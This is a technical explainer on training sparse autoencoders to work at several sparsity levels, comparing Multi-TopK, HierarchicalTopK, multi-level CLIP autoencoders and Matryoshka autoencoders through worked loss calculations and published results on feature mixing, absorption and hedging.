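A TopK autoencoder reconstructs poorly at values of $k$ other than the one used in training because its loss only measures the error of reconstructions that use exactly $k$ latents. Multi-level training adds the errors of reconstructions that use fewer or more latents. Multi-TopK adds one reconstruction with more latents, HierarchicalTopK averages the error over every number of latents up to a maximum, and an autoencoder for the image model CLIP uses a series of reconstructions, each with twice as many latents as the last.

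### One extra term above k

Gao and colleagues proposed Multi-TopK to stop the error from rising above the training $k$. It adds up TopK losses for several values of $k$, and they found that two are enough:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(k)$ is the squared error with the $k$ strongest latents. With $k = 32$, the second term measures the error with 128.

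In plain TopK training at $k = 32$, a latent that ranks between 33rd and 128th on a token gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss on that token, even if its score comes only from overlap with stronger latents. In the earlier example, a third latent scored 0.75 on an input that two others already reconstructed exactly, and including it raised the squared error by 0.56. Under Multi-TopK, the longer sum includes such a latent during training. In the example, this adds $0.56/8 = 0.07$ to the loss, and gradient descent lowers the latent's score.

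With this loss, the code was progressive over the whole range of inference $k$, but its error at the training $k$ was slightly higher than plain TopK's. Above the training L0, plain TopK had a higher error with a fixed threshold than with a fixed number of latents, but for Multi-TopK the two curves nearly coincided. This makes sense if the extra loss term corrects the scores of weaker latents, since a threshold keeps more of them on some tokens.

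Multi-TopK doesn't train reconstructions that use fewer than $k$ latents, so its extra loss term gives no direct reason to expect better results than plain TopK when $k$ is lowered after training.

### A term for every k

HierarchicalTopK trains the shorter sums. It is the multi-level loss of Balagansky and colleagues, whose autoencoder kept more latents in use than TopK or BatchTopK when $k$ fell. It averages the errors of all the partial sums up to a maximum $K$:

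$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|x - \hat{x}_j\|_2^2.$$

Computing each sum from scratch with $K = 128$ would mean adding $1 + 2 + \dots + 128 = 8{,}256$ scaled directions per token. But each partial sum contains the previous one, so a running sum needs only 128:

1. Run the encoder and sort the $K$ largest latent values from strongest to weakest.
2. Start with the remainder $r_0 = x - b_{\text{dec}}$.
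3. For each rank $j$ from 1 to $K$, subtract that latent's contribution, so that $r_j = r_{j-1} - z_{(j)}d_{(j)}$, and add $\|r_j\|_2^2$ to a total.
4. Divide the total by $K$.

The published code builds up the reconstruction instead of reducing the remainder, which gives the same errors.

In the "Canada" example, the latents had values 5, 3, 2 and 1 and orthogonal directions of length 1. The squared remainder starts at 39 and falls to 14, 5, 1 and 0 as the latents are added to the sum in that order. With $K = 4$, the HierarchicalTopK loss is $(14 + 5 + 1 + 0)/4 = 5$, while the TopK loss at $k = 4$ is 0.

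### How rank affects training

The latent ranked $r$ is missing from the first $r - 1$ sums and present in the other $K - r + 1$. With $K = 128$, the strongest latent on a token enters all 128 loss terms, the one ranked 64th enters 65, and the weakest enters one. The gradient for the value of the latent ranked $r$ combines the remainders from all the sums that include it:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{(r)}} = -\frac{2}{K}\; d_{(r)} \cdot \sum_{j=r}^{K} r_j.$$

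The TopK loss includes only the last remainder, $r_K$, so a strong latent can point in a slightly wrong direction without raising the loss, as long as weaker latents correct the error by the end of the sum. The HierarchicalTopK loss also includes the errors of shorter sums, so the same mistake raises the loss when a sum contains the strong latent but not the later corrections. This trains strong latents to reconstruct the input well with few others.

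If the directions are orthogonal and all $K$ latents reconstruct the token exactly, the loss simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K} (r-1)\, z_{(r)}^2.$$

The loss penalizes each latent according to its rank. In the "Canada" example, this gives $(0 \times 25 + 1 \times 9 + 2 \times 4 + 3 \times 1)/4 = 5$, as before. Training can lower this penalty by putting more of the activation into the first few latents, which is consistent with the larger activations that Balagansky and colleagues observed. The penalty also keeps the loss positive for a dictionary with a perfect full reconstruction, so training can continue to change it.

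### One autoencoder against several

Balagansky and colleagues trained one HierarchicalTopK autoencoder with $K = 128$ and 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared it with TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders trained separately at $K = 32$, 64 and 128, and with JumpReLU autoencoders trained with several sparsity penalties. The single autoencoder matched or beat the separate ones in explained variance at every L0 up to 128.

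One would not expect HierarchicalTopK to match a dedicated TopK autoencoder at $k = 32$. Both have the same architecture, and the dedicated autoencoder minimises exactly the error that the comparison measures, so with perfect training its error couldn't be higher. If HierarchicalTopK does better at 32, its loss must have helped training find a better solution. One possible reason is that each token trains up to 128 latents instead of 32, so rarer latents are trained faster.

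The loss covers only sums of up to 128 latents, so a user who may want more latents later has to choose a larger $K$ from the start.

Like Multi-TopK, the HierarchicalTopK autoencoder can select active latents using either a fixed count or a threshold. At an average of 64 active latents, both methods gave nearly the same explained variance.

Gerasimov and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later reported less favourable results for HierarchicalTopK on GPT-2. At 64 active latents, it left about 15 percent more variance unexplained than plain TopK. A plain TopK autoencoder would need only about 43 active latents to match HierarchicalTopK at 64, based on interpolation between their TopK results at 32 and 48.

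The GPT-2 dictionary had 16,384 latents, a quarter as many as the Gemma dictionary. An autoencoder that has to work at many values of $k$ may need extra latents, such as one for a combined direction when $k$ is small and separate ones for its components when $k$ is large, and a smaller dictionary has less room for them. The two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, so we can't tell from them which of these differences mattered.

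The original evidence comes only from Gemma 2 2B and a sample of one web-text collection, and Balagansky and colleagues say the method still needs tests on other architectures and datasets.

### How many loss terms are necessary

Balagansky and colleagues also trained with only some of the loss terms, keeping those at $k = 1$ and at multiples of 8, 16, 32 or 64. Using multiples of 8 left 17 terms and gave the same performance as all 128. Using multiples of 64 left only the terms at 1, 64 and 128, and performance was clearly worse below 128 latents.

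The fraction of loss terms that include a latent of a given rank suggests why:

| Rank on the token | Every $k$ | Every 8th | Every 64th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 96 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Using every 8th term of the loss gives fractions close to those of the full loss. With every 64th term, the latents ranked 2nd to 64th all enter the same terms, so the loss does not reward ranking the more important ones first. The sum of the first 32 latents can then leave out parts of the reconstruction that it should have included. However, the version with every 64th term extrapolated better above 128 latents, and Balagansky and colleagues do not explain why.

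### Training cost

Dropping terms from the loss saves negligible time because the full loss already takes little compute. With a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the encoder compares each token with 65,536 patterns, while the decoder adds up only 128 directions. Even doubling the decoder's computation would add little to the total.

Memory could be a bigger problem. A simple implementation stores all 128 partial reconstructions of every token. Each reconstruction has 2,304 numbers, so a training batch of about 8,000 tokens requires storing roughly 2.4 billion numbers. Balagansky and colleagues wrote GPU code that computes the errors without storing the partial sums, and its peak memory use was almost the same as TopK's.

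With equally optimized code, a training step took 10.05 milliseconds with HierarchicalTopK and 9.92 with plain TopK, so the extra terms in the loss add about 1.3 percent. The paper describes its loss as faster than TopK because it compares against the code that Gao and colleagues had released, which took 10.48 milliseconds. These timings are for batches of 64 tokens, where fixed work such as updating the weights takes up a larger share of each step, so the percentage increase could be higher at the batch size used for training. The added time would still be far less than the time needed to train a second autoencoder.

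### Explanation scores at low and high k

Balagansky and colleagues also tested whether the latents stay interpretable at higher $k$. They used a detection score, which measures how well an automatically written description predicts when a latent fires. The HierarchicalTopK autoencoder scored almost the same with 128 active latents as with 32. Separately trained TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders tended to score lower when trained at 128 than at 32.

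The HierarchicalTopK latents fired less often and more strongly, which Balagansky and colleagues suggest may explain the latents' scores. Stability across random seeds may be another reason. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that reappear across seeds get higher detection scores than those that don't, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores. HierarchicalTopK produced more of these stable latents than TopK did.

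The comparison relies only on an automated score, and Balagansky and colleagues say that studies with human users are still needed. A latent can also score highly without representing a meaningful feature. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, some latents still had high detection scores.

### Doubling k up to the whole dictionary

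Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, use a similar loss with a much wider range of $k$. CLIP is a model that maps images and their captions into a shared space, so that a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" get similar vectors. Their autoencoder uses powers of two for $k$, up to the number of latents in the dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i\, \|x - \hat{x}_{k_i}\|_2^2, \qquad k_i = 2^i.$$

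Here $h$ is the number of levels, about a dozen for a dictionary of 6,144 latents. In the uniform version, every weight $\alpha_i$ is 1. In the reverse version, $\alpha_i = h - i + 1$, so the weight falls from $h$ at the smallest $k$ to 1 at the largest.

Zaigrajew and colleagues call this a Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls, because the latents active at one $k$ are a subset of those active at the next larger $k$. The name more often refers to autoencoders that nest parts of the dictionary. In their CLIP autoencoder, any latent can be in the smallest set for a given input if it activates strongly enough.

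The larger values of $k$ let the user drop the limit after training and keep every latent with a positive score, so the number kept varies from image to image. Without the limit, only the terms at small $k$ encourage sparsity, so the reverse version, which gives those terms larger weights, produces sparser codes.

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained on 768-number CLIP vectors from captioned web images and tested on ImageNet. They report sparsity as the percentage of latents at zero, which also gives the average number active:

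| Autoencoder (6,144 latents) | Latents at zero | Active latents | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $\lambda = 0.003$ | 64.9% | 2,157 | 0.004 |
| TopK, $k = 64$ | 95.0% | 307 | 0.172 |
| TopK, $k = 256$ | 90.0% | 614 | 0.011 |
| Multi-level, uniform weights | 74.8% | 1,548 | 0.002 |
| Multi-level, reverse weights | 82.9% | 1,051 | 0.007 |

The multi-level autoencoders have very low error, but they use more active latents than the CLIP vector has dimensions. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the dimension of the input. An FVU of 0.002 with about 1,500 latents is therefore weak evidence of how the autoencoder would perform with 30.

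The figures for TopK are also puzzling. An autoencoder limited to 64 active latents should have 99 percent of its latents at zero, not 95. The percentages would make sense if the evaluation removed the limit and kept all positive scores. In that case, the TopK autoencoders ran with far more active latents than their training $k$, and part of their error comes from that mismatch.

A separate test avoids this problem by varying the inference $k$. As it increased, TopK autoencoders trained at $k = 32$ and $k = 64$ stopped improving soon after their training $k$, while the multi-level autoencoders kept improving. The multi-level autoencoders did slightly worse than TopK trained at $k = 32$ when $k$ was very low, but overtook it as $k$ grew. Their small disadvantage at low $k$ resembles the one Multi-TopK had at its main $k$.

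Zaigrajew and colleagues also trained versions with only two levels, 128 and 256. These did about as well as the better of the two TopK autoencoders trained at those levels, with a sparsity similar to that of the 128 autoencoder. The levels therefore don't need to extend to the whole dictionary to provide much of the flexibility.

Their code runs the decoder separately for each level, which they list as a limitation. The running sum in HierarchicalTopK avoids most of this repeated work.

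### Whether the low-k terms cause mixing

HierarchicalTopK's loss includes terms at $k = 1$, 2 and 3 even if every token has dozens of active features. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, training with too few active latents per token makes each latent mix parts of several features. The terms at higher $k$ might prevent this, or the low-$k$ terms might cause mixing in an autoencoder that would otherwise avoid it.

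Their two-feature example can test this. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40 percent of inputs, both features occur on another 40 percent, and neither occurs on the rest. The second latent stays at $f_2$, and the first contains an amount $e$ of feature 2:

$$l_1 = \frac{f_1 + e f_2}{\sqrt{1+e^2}}.$$

As before, the encoder and decoder share weights and have no biases. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't apply the example to a multi-level loss, so the calculation below is new and unpublished.

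At $k = 1$, some mixing lowers the expected error, as before. At $k = 2$, the second latent already supplies all of feature 2, so anything the first latent adds is surplus. The expected errors are

$$E_1(e) = 0.4\,\frac{e^2 + (1-e)^2}{1+e^2}, \qquad E_2(e) = 0.4\,\frac{3e^2}{1+e^2}.$$

Setting the derivative of $E_1$ to zero gives $e^2 + e - 1 = 0$, so $E_1$ is lowest at $e = 0.618$. $E_2$ is lowest at $e = 0$. Their average, which is the HierarchicalTopK loss with $K = 2$, is lowest at $e = 0.236$, the positive root of $e^2 + 4e - 1 = 0$. Multi-TopK with $k = 1$ gives a best $e$ between those of $E_1$ and $E_2$, because the longer sum in its loss has a weight of only one eighth.

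| Training loss | Best $e$ | Similarity of $l_1$ to feature 1 | Error at $k = 1$ | Error at $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ only | 0.618 | 0.85 | 0.153 | 0.332 |
| Multi-TopK, $k = 1$ | 0.526 | 0.89 | 0.157 | 0.260 |
| Average of $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ | 0.236 | 0.97 | 0.242 | 0.063 |
| $k = 2$ only | 0 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0 |

In this example, multi-level training produces a latent that is much cleaner than one trained at $k = 1$ but still not correct. Training at $k = 2$ alone would have produced the correct latent. Compared with that, multi-level training improves reconstruction at $k = 1$ but introduces a small error at $k = 2$.

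A larger $K$ weakens the effect. With only two features, all the sums from $k = 2$ upwards are identical, so raising $K$ to 10 leaves the $k = 1$ term with a tenth of the weight, and the best $e$ falls to 0.036. It never reaches zero, however large $K$ is, because a small amount of mixing reduces the error at $k = 1$ in proportion to $e$ but raises the error at higher $k$ only in proportion to $e^2$.

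The same holds for more features under the assumptions of the mixing theorem. The HierarchicalTopK loss is an average of losses at different $k$, so its slope is the average of their slopes. At the correct dictionary, each of these slopes is negative or zero, and the slope at $k = 1$ is negative for any two features that sometimes occur together. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum of the HierarchicalTopK loss, however large $K$ is. A decoder bias would change the amount and possibly the sign of the mixing, as it did for a single $k$.

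### When a combined latent costs nothing

So far the second latent has stayed at $f_2$, and the encoder has shared the decoder's weights. Real autoencoders have neither restriction, so the low-$k$ terms can do more harm in them.

An alternative dictionary has one latent for feature 1 and another for the combination of both features. If a separate encoder makes each latent fire only on its own kind of input, the error is zero at both $k = 1$ and $k = 2$.

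Plain TopK training at $k = 2$ gives the combined dictionary and the correct one the same loss, zero, since both reconstruct everything. Adding a $k = 1$ term to the loss makes the combined dictionary the better solution, even though it is wrong. The correct dictionary has an error of 0.4 at $k = 1$, so its average loss over the two levels is 0.2, while the combined dictionary's is still zero.

Researchers call this outcome absorption. Feature 1 is the more general one, since it occurs both alone and with feature 2. Its latent doesn't fire when feature 2 is present, so someone using that latent to find all the inputs with feature 1 would miss those that also have feature 2.

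The example is unusually favourable to combined latents because it has only one combination. With dozens of features, partial mixing is more likely than a perfect set of combined latents, though common combinations could still have their own latents.

### Which levels are too low on a language model

How much of this applies to Gemma 2 depends on how many features are active per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 is around 200 for dictionaries of 32,768 latents. If it is also roughly 200 for Balagansky and colleagues' larger dictionary, all 128 terms of their HierarchicalTopK loss use too few latents. Both HierarchicalTopK and plain TopK at $k = 128$ should then mix features, and HierarchicalTopK should mix them more because most of its loss terms use fewer than 128 latents.

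Training with a $K$ well above 200 would be a fairer test of whether multi-level training can avoid mixing. At $K = 800$, about three quarters of the terms would use at least 200 latents. But the terms at small $k$ have the largest errors, so their influence on the directions could exceed their share of the terms. Using fewer low-$k$ terms or weighting them less would reduce mixing but worsen reconstruction with few latents.

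Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed L0 during training, but their runs used only one L0 at a time. In multi-level training, loss terms whose L0 is too low and terms whose L0 is high enough act on the same weights throughout, so these experiments don't settle how the terms would interact.

### Evidence from trained autoencoders

The explanation scores can't establish Balagansky and colleagues' claim that the latents of their autoencoder remain disentangled at every $k$ up to $K$. The scores depend on when a latent fires, not on its decoder direction, so shuffling the decoder directions left them unchanged in Chanin's 2026 audit. A latent could therefore have a high score even if its decoder direction combines parts of several features.

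Two of their other results are consistent with mixing. In the HierarchicalTopK autoencoder, the strongest latents on a token overlap most with their neighbours in the ranking, as we would expect if several of them contained the same feature. Balagansky and colleagues also say that their loss allows accurate reconstruction even at $k = 1$, which would be surprising if a single latent held only one of about 200 features. But features of very unequal strength could produce both results without mixing, so neither is strong evidence for it.

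Zaigrajew and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between decoder directions in the CLIP autoencoders. It was 0.002 for both multi-level versions, 0.002 for TopK at $k = 64$, and 0.003 for TopK at $k = 256$. This suggests that the low-$k$ terms didn't make the directions overlap much more. However, they appear to have averaged signed similarities, so positive and negative overlaps would cancel.

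Zaigrajew and colleagues also tried to name latents by matching their decoder directions to CLIP's vectors for words. Among latents with very high activations, a smaller share had a valid name in the TopK autoencoders than in the multi-level ones. The researchers take this as a sign that strict sparsity limits create composite features. If so, adding higher values of $k$ reduces the problem, as in the two-feature calculation. But the method identified only 140 valid concepts among the 6,144 latents of the reverse-weighted autoencoder, leaving most of the dictionary untested.

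*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent evidence on absorption. The researchers trained several autoencoder designs, including the multi-level design of Zaigrajew and colleagues, on CLIP, DINOv2 and the image representations of Gemma 4 E2B. They linked a general latent to a more specific one if the general latent was usually active when the specific one was. One resulting hierarchy groups bird species under "birds" and divides chickens further into roosters, hens and eggs.

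On CLIP, the multi-level autoencoder had 1,147 latents at the third level of the hierarchy or deeper, compared with 80 for TopK and at most a few for the other designs. Its general latents also fired together with their specific ones more consistently than TopK's did. This contradicts the prediction from the combined-latent example that the general latent would stop firing. The range of $k$ may explain the difference. Most levels in the CLIP design allow dozens to thousands of latents to fire, so a general latent can fire alongside a specific one in most of the loss terms.

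But Grandien and colleagues found a weaker form of absorption in all the designs that produced a hierarchy, including the multi-level one. When a specific latent was strongly active, its general latent tended to be less active, though it didn't turn off. Mixing could cause this, because if the direction for "tennis racket" already contains part of "tennis", the reconstruction needs less from the "tennis" latent. They didn't compare decoder directions with known features, so their results can't confirm that explanation.

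Gerasimov and colleagues found higher agreement between random seeds for HierarchicalTopK on GPT-2, but this doesn't resolve the question either, since two seeds can learn the same mixtures. At 64 latents, HierarchicalTopK's stability and explained variance resembled those of a TopK autoencoder trained at a lower $k$. This would be consistent with the low-$k$ terms largely shaping the dictionary.

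One could test this directly on the synthetic 50-feature data, which has a true L0 of 11, by training HierarchicalTopK autoencoders with $K$ set to 11, 22 and 44 and comparing their directions with the true features. If the result of the two-feature calculation also holds here, all three would mix features, but less as $K$ grows. Training the same autoencoders without the loss terms for $k < 11$ would show how much of the mixing those terms cause.

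## Matryoshka autoencoders: nesting by dictionary size

A Matryoshka autoencoder, in the more common sense of the name, varies the size of the dictionary. Its latents have one fixed order for all tokens, and its loss requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input without the rest. This is meant to keep general latents intact as the dictionary grows. The multi-level losses of HierarchicalTopK and the CLIP autoencoder instead vary $k$ and rank the latents separately for each token. Papers call both designs hierarchical, but nesting the dictionary doesn't directly train an autoencoder to work at several values of $k$.

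### The loss over prefixes

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose a series $\mathcal{M}$ of increasing sizes, the last of which is the full dictionary. For each size $m$, they reconstruct the input from the first $m$ latents, called a prefix, and add up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i \Big\|_2^2.$$

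The training loss also includes the usual auxiliary term for dead latents. On language models, a single BatchTopK selection over the whole dictionary determines the values $z_i$, so a prefix has no $k$ of its own. It may contain few active latents on some tokens.

Suppose the four latents of the "Canada" example are stored in the order "noun", "country", "starts with C", "North America", and the prefixes have sizes 1, 2 and 4. The last column shows a multi-level loss with $k$ = 1, 2 and 4 for comparison.

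| Latent, in dictionary order | Value at "Canada" | Prefix losses that include it | Multi-level losses that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| noun | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| country | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| starts with C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| North America | 3 | 1 | 2 |

"Noun" is the weakest latent at "Canada", but it enters all three prefix losses because it comes first in the dictionary. The prefixes leave squared errors of 38, 13 and 0, while the strongest 1, 2 and 4 latents would leave 14, 5 and 0. Putting "country" first would reduce the error at "Canada", but every token has to use the same order. Training tends to put general latents early because a latent that is useful on many tokens lowers the first loss more often.

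For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used 65,536 latents and prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents are included in all five losses, while the last 34,816, more than half the dictionary, are included in only one.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Nesting is meant to prevent feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on inputs where a more specific one fires. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate it with the features "starts with S" and "short". The word "short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder with a separate latent for each feature would activate both on that word. It can activate one fewer by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent, so that the general latent doesn't fire on "short".

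If both features have strength 1 and orthogonal directions, the combined latent reconstructs them as accurately as the two separate ones. With TopK, combining them frees one of the token's $k$ active latents to represent another feature. An L1 penalty is also lower for the combined latent, because a latent of length 1 reconstructs both features with a value of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while the values of the separate latents add up to 2.

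Nesting changes this calculation if the general latent is inside a prefix and the specific one is outside it. On "short", the prefix cannot use the specific latent, so it misses both features and has a squared error of 2 unless the general latent fires, which reduces the error to 1. Keeping the general latent active therefore lowers the inner loss, though it still takes the place of another latent that could have improved the full reconstruction elsewhere.

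Nesting protects against absorption only between latents in different groups. If both latents are among the last 34,816, every loss that includes one also includes the other, so absorption still reduces the number of active latents by one, as it would without nesting.

Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption using the first letters of words. They train a linear classifier on the language model's activations to recognise each letter, then find the latents that best detect the same letter. Absorption has occurred on a token if the classifier detects the letter but those latents do not, and another latent contributes a large part of the activation's component along the classifier's direction. The original test required that latent to contribute at least 40 percent. A later version also counts partial absorption and cases where several latents share that contribution.

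### From a toy hierarchy to Gemma 2

Bussmann and colleagues first tested nesting on a tree of features in 20 dimensions, where a child feature could occur only with its parent. They trained an ordinary ReLU autoencoder and a Matryoshka one, each with 20 latents, one for each feature. In the ordinary autoencoder, parent latents stopped firing when their children fired, and the children's decoder directions included the parent's. In the Matryoshka autoencoder, the parents kept firing and each direction closely matched its own feature, though small overlaps remained.

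Absorption also appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. An autoencoder with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a separately trained autoencoder with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had specific latents for the two names and a general one that also fired on both.

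On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues trained five Matryoshka autoencoders, with an average L0 of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They compared these with existing autoencoders of other designs, trained on the same data in the same order. The results at an L0 of 40 show the trade-off:

| Measure at an L0 of 40 | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
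| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

The Matryoshka autoencoder left about 7 percent more variance unexplained. This is expected, since its general latents keep firing where BatchTopK would have used the active latents for something else. Its reconstructions were slightly worse than BatchTopK's at every L0. But at higher L0s they harmed Gemma's predictions about as little as the other designs' reconstructions did, so the extra error there was mostly in directions that matter little for prediction. Training took about 50 percent longer.

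The difference in absorption is far larger than the difference in reconstruction, but it was measured on only one kind of feature, the spelling of a word. Other measures are consistent with it. Matryoshka directions were less similar to their nearest neighbours. When Bussmann and colleagues trained a second, smaller autoencoder on the decoder directions themselves, it explained 55 percent of the variance in a BatchTopK dictionary and 42 percent in a Matryoshka one, so the Matryoshka directions shared fewer components.

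Nesting made no clear difference on a model trained only on chess games, where board positions provide known features. The Matryoshka autoencoders did about as well as the others up to an L0 of 150 and somewhat worse above it. The model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 is high.

### Results by L0 and dictionary size

*SAEBench* compares Matryoshka autoencoders with six other designs over a wider range of L0. With 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka design did best on five of eight measures, mainly at L0s between 40 and 200. Above 200 it often had no advantage. Absorption tended to decrease in all the designs as L0 rose, presumably because saving one active latent matters less when more are available. Training at a higher L0 might therefore achieve part of what nesting does at an L0 of 40, but with more active latents per token.

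As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption became clearly worse in every design except Matryoshka, where it worsened only slightly. A larger dictionary has room for more specific latents, which allows more absorption. In their March 2025 update, Karvonen and colleagues warn that the gains from nesting may shrink or vanish in small dictionaries.

Two of the five measures now look doubtful. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as texts in which every nurse is female and every professor male. It then removes the latents for gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents for one category and checks that only the classifier for that category gets worse. Chanin audited these benchmarks and found that both scores fell during training when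 the test removed 500 latents, as though training made the autoencoders worse. He recommends against using either. Karvonen and colleagues also found no Matryoshka advantage on SCR for Pythia 160M, which they attribute to the smaller model's weaker representations of the tested concepts.

The remaining measures are absorption, probing, and the test of changing one fact about an entity without changing others. Chanin didn't audit the absorption score because it measures one specific failure, not overall quality. The score can also be misleading. In the first version of *SAEBench*, ReLU autoencoders seemed to absorb little, but after better training they absorbed the most. Karvonen and colleagues think the early result came from dead latents, since an autoencoder with few working latents has few specific ones that can absorb. Dead latents are unlikely to explain the Matryoshka result on the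 children's stories, because the specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue" were present.

The benchmarks are less useful for choosing between Matryoshka variants. Chanin trained versions with one to four levels, using three random seeds for each, and the versions differed reliably on only seven of 34 measures. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues chose five prefixes partly because three gave more absorption and ten gave worse reconstruction and explanation scores. Small differences like these on a single measure could come from the random seed.

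### Feature hedging in small dictionaries

An inner prefix of 2,048 latents is effectively a small dictionary, so its latents can mix in correlated features that have no latent of their own. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature hedging*. It can occur whenever features are correlated and worsens as the dictionary shrinks, whereas absorption occurs only when features form a hierarchy and worsens as the dictionary grows.

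In one of their examples, feature 1 occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 10 percent, while feature 2 never occurs alone. There is one latent, with direction $(f_1 + e f_2)/\sqrt{1+e^2}$, and its encoder and decoder share weights. The expected error is

$$E_{\text{in}}(e) = \frac{0.3\,e^2 + 0.1\,(1-e)^2}{1+e^2}.$$

A clean latent ($e = 0$) has an error of 0.1. The error is lowest, about 0.07, at $e = 0.30$. An L1 penalty doesn't move this minimum to a different $e$.

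Chanin and colleagues analyse only the single latent, but their example can be extended to a full Matryoshka autoencoder, which could have a second latent for feature 2 outside the prefix. If this latent points along $f_2$ and fires whenever feature 2 is present, the error of the full dictionary is $0.5\,e^2/(1+e^2)$, which is lowest at $e = 0$. The sum of the two losses is lowest at $e = 0.12$, so the outer loss removes more than half of the mixing but not all of it.

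To measure hedging on Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training it, alongside a copy without the additions. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that a new latent now represented, the old latent's decoder direction should move away from the new latent's. One new latent responded to code for linking style sheets to web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used in such links.

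This measure of hedging was much higher in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, a range that includes the smallest prefixes of the Gemma autoencoders. It remained above zero even at 65,536 latents. L0 had much less effect. In BatchTopK autoencoders with L0 between about 5 and 200, only very low values seemed to increase hedging, and only slightly.

The small effect of L0 is compatible with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that a low L0 causes features to mix. The test adds latents but leaves $k$ unchanged, so it detects features that had no latent before. Two features that already have latents can still mix because $k$ allows too few latents to fire at once, and adding a latent for a third feature would do little to separate them.

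Hedging may also explain a distortion that *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports in Matryoshka autoencoders, though the study doesn't test this explanation. It used a tree of 20 features with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. The Matryoshka autoencoder kept parents and children apart, but the latents for children of the same parent had negative cosine similarity. Suppose the parent's latent contains a small amount $c$ of each child's direction $f_i$. When child 1 is present, the parent's latent also adds $c$ of children 2 and 3, so the best direction for child 1's latent is $(1-c)f_1 - c f_2 - c f_3$. With $c = 0.1$, the latents for two of these children have a cosine similarity of about −0.2.

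### Weighting the inner losses

Chanin and colleagues propose multiplying the loss of each prefix by a weight $\beta_m$. Absorption makes the parent latent's encoder respond negatively to the child feature, which keeps the latent inactive when the child is present. Hedging makes the encoder respond positively to the child feature, so the right weight could make the two effects cancel.

They tested this on a parent feature active on 25 percent of inputs, with three children that were each active on 15 percent of the parent's inputs. The inner prefix contained a single latent, which mixed in the children when only the inner loss shaped it and absorbed them when the inner loss was removed. A weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect latent. In the two-feature example above, the same weight would reduce $e$ from 0.12 to 0.04.

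The Gemma 2 2B experiments used five prefixes of 128 to 32,768 latents at $k = 40$ and set each inner prefix's weight to a fixed fraction of the next larger prefix's weight. A fraction of about 0.75 gives weights of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. Across ten seeds, this weighting did better than both equal weights and an ordinary autoencoder on probing, on TPP, and on keeping each first letter in one latent, and absorption stayed low. Since TPP has proved unreliable, the probing and first-letter results are the better evidence for this remedy.

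Bussmann and colleagues found a similar trade-off with different loss weights. Weighting each loss by the number of latents its prefix adds, which favours the full dictionary, made Gemma's predictions about as accurate as with BatchTopK but increased absorption. They also found that stopping the outer losses from changing the inner latents reduced absorption at low L0 but made probing worse, as one would expect if the inner latents hedged more.

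Chanin and colleagues show that a single weight per prefix sometimes can't correct all the latents. The best weight depends on how often a child feature occurs with its parent, and a prefix contains latents for many parents. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

### Whether early latents survive

Discarding the later part of the dictionary is a second way to make a trained Matryoshka autoencoder sparser. Bussmann and colleagues tried this with an autoencoder of 36,864 latents and an average L0 of 32. Its first 2,304 latents had an average L0 of 22, so keeping only those removes about a third of the firings. With a fixed threshold, the remaining latents fire exactly as before, and training has already optimised the reconstruction they produce on their own.

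The truncated autoencoders explained less variance than BatchTopK autoencoders trained separately at the same size and L0. As the prefix grew, the two kinds differed less in how much their reconstructions harmed Gemma's predictions. Training an autoencoder for the intended size and L0 therefore still has an advantage over truncating a nested one. Even the smallest prefix reduces L0 only modestly.

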